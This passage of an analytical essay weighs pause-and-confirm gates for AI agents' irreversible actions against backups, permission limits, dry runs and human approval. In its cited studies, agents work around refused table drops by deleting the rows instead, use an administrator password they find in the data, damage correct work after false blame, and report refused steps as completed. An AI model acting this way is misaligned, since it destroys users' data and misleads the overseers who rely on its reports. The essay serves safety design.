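Suppose deleting the wrong database would be 50 times as bad as pausing. If users correct every misreading, the agent should pause whenever *p*, the probability that it has misread the instruction, is above 2%. If they correct only 60% of misreadings, the threshold rises to 3.3%, because a pause is less likely to prevent the deletion.

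*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to long tasks, where an early mistake forces the agent to redo later work. Its model places checkpoints to minimise total time. In a study with 48 participants, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, so a pause can sometimes save more time than it takes. But the model assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, which it can't do after deleting a database that has no backup.

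### Most pauses would be false alarms

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 1,000 irreversible calls rest on a misreading, and the gate stops 60% of those and 20% of the sound calls. It then pauses 12 misread calls and 196 sound ones, so 5.8% of its 208 pauses are warranted. The other eight misread calls go ahead. Confirming every call would mean 1,000 pauses, 2% of them warranted.

These rates are about as good as the evidence on tool calls supports. Suppose the disagreement scores of sound and misread calls follow two normal curves with the same spread. For one cut-off to stop 60% of misread calls and 20% of sound ones, the means must be 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. Averaging the 60% of misread calls stopped and the 80% of sound calls let through gives only 0.70, because it ignores how the scores rank calls on the same side of the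 cut-off. The best score in the function-calling study had an average AUROC of about 0.78 too, but for detecting errors in general, not misreadings. Under this model, stopping 60% of misread calls with the 10% false-alarm rate used in earlier examples would need an AUROC of about 0.86.

The share of warranted pauses depends heavily on how common misreadings are:

| Misread calls per 1,000 | Pauses | Warranted pauses | Misread calls that go ahead |
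|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 280 | 42.9% | 80 |
| 50 | 220 | 13.6% | 20 |
| 20 | 208 | 5.8% | 8 |
| 5 | 202 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 0.4 |

The number of pauses barely falls as misreadings become rarer, because nearly all the pauses come from sound calls. At these rates, a paused call is at most three times as likely to be misread as an average call (60% ÷ 20%). In the last row, a user would answer more than 300 questions for each misreading caught.

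### When asking every time is better

Whether 208 pauses are worthwhile depends on *r*, and two experiments suggest very different values. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. People approved these 40.3% of the time overall, and 35.3% of the time when the action was permanently deleting an old timesheet. That suggests an *r* of about 60%. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests about 14%. Neither experiment involved misread instructions, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose.

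The table compares three policies over the same 1,000 calls, 20 of them misread. A pause costs 1 and a wrong action costs 50.

| Chance that the answer corrects a misreading | Never pause | Use the gate | Confirm every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 608 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 848 | 1,400 |
| 14% | 1,000 | 1,124 | 1,860 |

With inattentive users, the gate does worse than never pausing. If users catch 60% of misreadings when asked to confirm, the gate beats both never pausing and confirming every irreversible call, as long as a wrong action is between about 29 and 165 times as bad as a pause. Below that range the agent should act without pausing, and above it the agent should confirm every irreversible call, because 1% of calls are misread even when the samples agree (8 of 792).

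That upper limit is easy to exceed. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. If a pause took only those eight seconds, the gate would beat confirming everything only when the loss was worth less than about 22 minutes. Losing a database is usually far worse than that. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result for an automated guard on 125 coding actions, most of them risky or hard to judge. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for the worst kind of miss, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a person.

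Eight seconds is too low because it leaves out the interruption to other work, and an overnight run may stand idle for hours until someone answers. People in Yan's experiment also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. At that rate, users would refuse about 12 sound calls across the gate's 196 unnecessary pauses, while they would correct only about seven of the 12 misread calls.

The rule also treats each pause in isolation, but every prompt may make the user less careful with the next. Confirming every call shows the user all 20 misread calls, while the gate shows only 12. The gate therefore leads to more corrections only if users who answer 1,000 prompts catch misread calls less than 60% as often as users who answer 208. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' rejection rate fell further than that over a session, but answering 208 prompts could also make users less careful.

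Turan simulated this effect with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. The improvement follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows how asking less often could be safer but doesn't test this with real people.

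### One threshold for many tools

The rule needs a probability, but a disagreement score isn't one. Ye and colleagues point out that the entropy-based sampling scores they tested don't produce probabilities, so nobody can check whether a score of, say, 0.7 matches an observed frequency. A team can fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities, using past calls labelled as sound or misread. If the curve always rises, it leaves the ranking of calls unchanged, so it helps to place the threshold but doesn't make a weak score any better at separating sound calls from misread ones.

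The right curve may differ between tools. Suppose every sound deletion scores 0 bits and every misread deletion 0.5, while sound emails score 0.9, because the model words them in many ways, and misread emails score 1.4. Within each tool, the score separates sound calls from misread ones perfectly, but no single threshold does so for both tools. A threshold of 0.3 stops every email, and a threshold of 0.7 lets every misread deletion through. With equal numbers of calls in the four groups, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75.

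For this reason, Ye and colleagues combined several kinds of request in their tests, arguing that separate thresholds for each kind would generally be impractical. Pooling made little difference in their data. The likelihood of the whole call had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 on the four separate sets of requests and 0.76 on all four combined. But those requests all came from one benchmark, and an agent that deletes databases, sends emails and pays invoices handles a wider mix of requests.

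A harness knows which tool the agent is calling, so it could keep a separate threshold for each, but setting each threshold takes a lot of labeled data. If 2% of calls are misread, a team would have to label about 2,500 irreversible calls for one tool to find 50 misreadings. The team could instead use a benchmark full of vague instructions, but would then have to correct for the difference in base rate. With the error rates in the example, about 75% of the gate's pauses would catch a misreading on a benchmark where half the calls are misread, but only about 5.8% would at a 2% base rate.

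### Recognising an irreversible call

If the harness does not flag an irreversible call, the gate never checks it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested whether inexpensive models can identify hazardous calls from written rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Most of the models were "decision models", which return a probability for each question instead of generating text. The tests used 2,643 synthetic tool calls, including harmless look-alikes such as a dry run or a move to the trash.

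At first each rule was a one-sentence definition. Beno then added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. This raised the share of hazards detected on all 23 models available for the comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The table shows the results for Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for a commercial product.

| | Definition only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
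| Hazards detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Hazardous actions missed entirely | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Hazards detected, new scenarios | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Harmless actions interrupted, new scenarios | 25.0% | 6.7% |

The false-alarm rate for a single rule was only 2.5% with definitions alone, but 23 rules applied to every action, and a false alarm from any one of them interrupted it. The counterexamples presumably helped by settling borderline cases that the definitions left open. The exact command names mattered less, since the strongest models did about as well with general descriptions instead.

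If a recogniser missed 1.3% of irreversible calls, 13 in 1,000 would skip the gate. With 2% of calls misread, those 13 would include about 0.3 misreadings, provided missed calls are no more likely than others to be misread. The gate lets through eight, so recognition would be the stronger part of the system. Long scripts are an exception, because a recogniser that reads only the start could miss a deletion near the end. When Beno cut actions of more than 16 KiB down to their first 16 KiB, hazard detection fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models, though this test used only 20 actions.

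It also matters that these models read the whole call. Yan tested a classifier that saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. It failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and on repeated runs it changed the action labels of five out of ten difficult tools. Such an error exempts every call to that tool.

Beno works for a company that sells such a policy engine, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases. The rules also cover hazards that aren't strictly irreversible, such as reading passwords. In the main test, the models received only the call and basic details such as the working directory, not whether a backup existed, so a harness would have to check for backups separately.

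### What the question should show

People often don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about the requests they receive from agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which is encouraging for a gate that asks only about irreversible calls. These answers are self-reported, and people may be less careful in practice.

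Careful reading may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced defects without visible failures. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

Users are better placed to answer a question when it names the rival readings. Someone who typed "delete the old staging database" may not know whether a command is correct, but usually knows which database they meant. The list of databases suggested earlier could also state that none has a backup and include a "none of these" option in case the model never sampled the right reading. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that requests make reversibility clearer and separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

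No experiment has compared this kind of question with a plain "approve?" before an irreversible action. In a related study, *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) offered users permissions limited to particular files or recipients, instead of "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole tool. The 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under the ordinary prompt, and 15 preferred the new design. This shows that people will use more specific options, but not that they catch more misreadings.

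Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. They were checking finished answers to factual questions, which is harder than stating one's own intention. Still, a neat list of possible readings of an instruction could also create false confidence.

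Asking users to choose from a list can also introduce errors. A distracted user who clicks at random among three databases turns a correct call into a wrong one two times in three, whereas one who approves every yes-or-no prompt leaves correct calls unchanged. If users answered 5% of the 196 unnecessary questions at random, they would create six or seven new errors, more than half the number of misreadings the gate had stopped. The harness could ask for a second confirmation when the user picks a database that few of the samples targeted.

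### Extra model calls and delay

Running the gate only on irreversible calls avoids most of the computation it would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls made through its public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude labelled the calls, the data cover only one provider's customers, and the share would be much higher for an agent that tidies servers. At 0.8%, 125,000 tool calls would include 1,000 irreversible ones. The table assumes that the agent normally uses one model call per tool call and that the gate samples ten readings.

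| When the harness samples | Tool calls sampled | Extra model calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 125,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,000% |
| Before irreversible calls only, with perfect recognition | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Before calls flagged by a recogniser with Jev's error rates | about 6,900 | about 69,000 | 55% |

The last row is much higher than the one above it because harmless calls are much more common than irreversible ones. Flagging 4.8% of 124,000 harmless calls produces nearly 6,000 false flags, six times the number of irreversible calls. If samples also disagreed on 20% of those flagged calls, users would face almost 1,200 more pauses over actions that could do no lasting damage. The real number is probably lower, since Beno's harmless cases included some written to look dangerous. A second, slower check of flagged calls would probably still be worthwhile.

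The recogniser, Jev, is cheap to run. It took a median of 120 milliseconds per request and cost $0.46 per 1,000 requests, so checking all 125,000 calls would cost about $58. It would have to check about 125 calls to find each irreversible one, adding about 15 seconds of delay in total across those calls.

The ten samples can run at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest one. PROUR's three-step measurement takes longer, because each step needs the results of the one before. With a model that reasons for a minute before it answers, either method would take longer than the eight seconds a user needs to answer a prompt. If the user is already watching the screen, asking would be quicker, and sampling is worthwhile only because it saves the user's attention.

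## How does the gate compare with other safeguards?

A stability gate addresses only one of the four kinds of doubt an agent can have, doubt about what the user meant. Most other safeguards address one of the other three, or limit the loss regardless of its cause.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stability gate | An irreversible call on which sampled readings disagree | What the user meant |
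| Confirming every irreversible call | Any irreversible call | Any of the four, if the user notices the problem |
| Evidence rule | An attempt to undo finished work | What is true of the system |
| Enforced task state | A call that conflicts with the recorded status of a step | Whether the action is authorised |
| Restricted permissions | A call outside what the agent's account may do | Whether the action is authorised |
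| Dry run | A call that the tool can preview | What is true of the system |
| Delayed deletion and backups | Any deletion or overwrite they cover | None, but they limit the loss |

Compared with confirming every irreversible call, the stability gate's main advantage is fewer interruptions.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks through a gate that asks for approval unless an action is read-only or fully restorable. The gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule of asking before every write. A stability gate would reduce this to about one request every three runs if samples disagreed on 20% of the 1,904 calls.

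### When someone wrongly blames the agent

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested safeguards against a different kind of mistake. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent inherits or completes correct work. A message then blames that work for a later problem, without naming a fix. The accusation is always false, but the evidence that would disprove it is in an outside system that the agent can't read. The workspace contains only records of why the work was done that way, so the right response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

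In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved certificate setting for a certificate mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting after acknowledging that no replacement certificate existed and that the removal would disable encrypted connections to the site.

The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of later events, such as 60 encrypted connections to a site, against the state the agent left behind. They counted a run as over-correction if any event failed. Across 14 models in Claude Code, the over-correction rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

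They then tried three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses:

- An evidence rule in the agent's instructions required new, checkable evidence from the workspace before the agent reversed or deleted verified work.
- A gate in the harness held irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time.
- A block stopped the next irreversible call after a detector found signs in the transcript that the agent had accepted false blame or ignored the evidence.

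| Intervention | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Block after a detected failure | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The three interventions differ little overall, but much more within some systems. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol damaged work in 31.7% of runs under the evidence rule, but in only 10.0% with the block. For MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code, the evidence rule did better, at 5.1% against 8.2% with the block. Across the eight combinations of model and harness, the evidence rule did best in two, and each of the other two interventions did best in three.

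Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a safeguard that blocked all corrections would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues don't measure how often their interventions would block a justified fix. If a true accusation would produce the same transcript, the proof by Zhao and colleagues shows that a check using only the transcript must block justified fixes as often as unjustified ones. The detector also looks for the failures this benchmark was built to produce, so it may do less well elsewhere.

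None of the three interventions compares samples, so they are a useful baseline for a stability gate. To justify its extra computation, the gate would have to reduce over-correction to about 12% with fewer interruptions. Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons to expect the gate to do poorly. An agent that interpreted "sort out the certificate mismatch" ten times would probably take it as a request to fix the mismatch every time, even though it is uncertain whether the setting caused the mismatch.

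The stronger models also often understood the situation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each cited the evidence for leaving correct work alone in 59% of the runs in which they went on to damage it. Sampling more readings of the instruction would not have helped much in those runs.

### Telling the agent or enforcing the rule

If an agent keeps breaking a rule that the harness can check, the harness can remind it of the rule or refuse the call. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares these options on simulated procurement projects. Each project has up to 18 steps, some of which depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. A run succeeds only if the agent performs every required step exactly as often as required, and does nothing else.

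The table shows the success of Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, with 128 runs per condition.

| How the status of each step reaches the agent | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction every turn, such as "already done, do not redo" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% |

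The checklist was a weak safeguard even though it was always correct. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then performed the step again. Reasoning narrowed the gaps, and the difference between instructing and enforcing was no longer statistically significant. A clearer brief also helped a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning. It succeeded in 16 of 32 runs when given only the conversation, and in all 32 when the brief stated that each step should happen only once.

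Enforcement didn't reduce how often the agent acted on ambiguous requests. The researchers added 111 requests that named two permitted steps without saying which one the user wanted. The agent acted on 32 of them behind the gate and on 31 with only the conversation. The gate "decides eligibility, not intent", as the paper puts it, so it had no basis for blocking either step.

A simpler rule might be enough here, although a stability gate also seems a natural fit. The harness used a model call, the matcher, to work out which step each request referred to, and the matcher found no single step for any of the 111 requests. A stricter version of the gate, which refuses any step the matcher did not select, would probably have stopped all 32 actions. Zhang and colleagues tested that version on other tasks but not on these requests.

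The matcher's own mistakes are a better case for probing the meaning. When another model reworded all the requests, success behind the gate fell from 100% to 78% in a set of 64 runs, while the agent that had only the conversation did no worse. Nearly all the mismatches came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher matched to a neighbouring step. The harness then reported that the work was done or blocked, so the agent skipped it. Resampling might well have missed this mistake because it recurred from run to run, but a paraphrase probe might have caught it because the matcher always matched the original wording, "place the main equipment order", correctly.

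Whether enforcement helps depends on how accurate the gate is. On an airline benchmark with written rules, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54% and let no rule-breaking change through. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise when a planned action is due, a gate that enforced the matcher's judgement lowered a smaller model's success from 63% to 55%. About 17 of its 22 refusals per run blocked an action that was due. A stability gate that often fires on clear instructions could do similar harm if it refuses calls instead of asking about them.

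Refusals can also mislead the user. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused a step, the smaller model replied as if it had done the work. When the harness reported the refusal to the model in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases. Any gate that holds a call should report the hold to the agent immediately.

### Once a wrong statement reaches the database

Other safeguards assume that some mistakes will get through. Kaya and colleagues found that 0% to about 15% of trials under default settings ended in permanent loss, depending on the database. The range across models was about as wide, so the choice of database mattered about as much as the choice of model, at least among the small models they tested.

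The databases differed mainly in what they could undo. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 trials, but Cassandra by default saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots recovered the data every time. On ClickHouse, recovery cut the number of trials with a loss from 68 to 17. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, but doesn't do this for deleted rows or emptied tables. The researchers added these recovery tests after seeing their first results, and ran them seconds after each mistake. If someone had taken more than eight minutes to notice that a ClickHouse table had been dropped, it would have been gone.

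They also ran 22 scripted mistakes, with no model involved, on four databases that had no default undo for a dropped table. A minimal backup, set up as each vendor recommends, reversed every loss of protected rows. These were ideal conditions, because the backup was fresh and there was no later work for a restore to erase.

**Restricted permissions** limit what the agent's account can do, however the agent reads the instruction. The researchers compared them with a filter that blocks destructive-looking commands. The table shows the share of scripted mistakes that each safeguard prevented on the three databases with user accounts.

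| Scripted mistake | Restricted permissions | Command filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 25% | 50% |
| Overwriting many rows | 0% | 100% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 0% | 0% |

The same team wrote the filter and the mistakes it was tested on, which makes the filter look more effective than it is, and known workarounds defeat it. The last row is closest to a misread instruction. The command is an ordinary deletion that the account is allowed to make, but it deletes the wrong thing. A separate account with access only to staging would have prevented this if someone had known in advance that the task belonged there.

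Restricting live agents' permissions helped where it blocked the operation that was causing the losses. On Valkey, the number of trials that lost original records fell from 48 of 432 to none, because the restricted account couldn't empty a whole database. On PostgreSQL it stayed at 21, because the account could still delete rows. Some agents worked around a refusal. In 6 of 36 PostgreSQL trials and 8 of 36 MySQL trials of a task about freeing disk space, the agent was refused permission to empty or drop a table and then deleted rows from it instead. Agents came across an administrator's password in the data in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them.

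Connection settings also affect whether a mistake does damage. One mistake emptied the production data on Valkey, but it would have failed on the SQL databases because sessions there did not open in the production data.

### What can the user get back?

A **dry run** reports what a command would do without doing it. Before the loss at DataTalks.Club, a dry run would presumably have listed the production database among the resources to destroy, but someone would still have had to read the list. A dry run is less useful against a misreading, since a preview of deleting `staging_old` looks correct to an agent that believes the user meant `staging_old`.

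**Delayed deletion** hides the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, and a **backup** keeps a separate copy. Both can protect the data even if the agent misreads the instruction in all ten samples. In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the data was recovered through a layer that the agent could not reach, and PocketOS's provider later changed its interface to delay deletions. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach. In many trials in the database study, the backup was lost because it was kept beside the original.

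Someone also has to notice the loss before the waiting period ends. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials where agents did damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, usually because it had run out of turns. They advise operators to compare the database before and after instead of relying on the agent's report.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring what an action changed:

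1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The DataTalks.Club deletion failed the second condition because the data was restored only a day later, from a snapshot held by Amazon's support staff. A sent email fails the third, since deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it. A completed payment also fails the third, because a refund may return the money but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, accepts the same limit. It calls for saving the state before any destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

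Restoring old data can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back an earlier version of a file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback, and fewer still could reverse outside effects such as payments. *AgentRewind* (2026) is a more complete design that restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps information from the failed attempt.

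### Where would a stability gate add protection?

The case for pausing is weaker when mistakes are easy to reverse. The earlier example had 20 misreadings in 1,000 calls, and counted a pause as a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion as a loss of 50. The total loss was 1,000 without pauses and 848 with the gate, assuming users corrected 60% of the misreadings they saw. If delayed deletion lets users reverse nine in ten wrong deletions, at a loss of 2 each, the average loss per wrong deletion falls from 50 to 6.8. The total is then 136 without pauses and about 295 with the gate, including 208 from the pauses themselves. When data has a good backup or deletion is delayed long enough, a stability gate would mostly duplicate a protection that also covers consistent misreadings.

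The gate would also duplicate any rule that can determine an action's target directly. If a user names three machines, the harness can compare those names with the targets in the agent's call. If a lookup returns two customers, the harness can require a detail that distinguishes them, as the street check did. If the agent's account can only access staging, the harness doesn't need to check whether the agent understood that the task was confined to staging. These rules need no samples, and they still work when the model is confidently wrong.

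The gate is more useful when an action has effects outside the user's systems, the account is authorized to access several targets, and the harness can't list the possible meanings in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the revised terms to the client", and the email thread includes the client's manager, its lawyer and an outside adviser. The agent has permission to email all of them, a preview would show a valid email, and no backup can recall it. The harness could hold the message for ten minutes, but that helps only if the user looks at it in time. If some samples address only the manager and others the whole thread, asking the user before sending could prevent a mistake that the other safeguards would let through.
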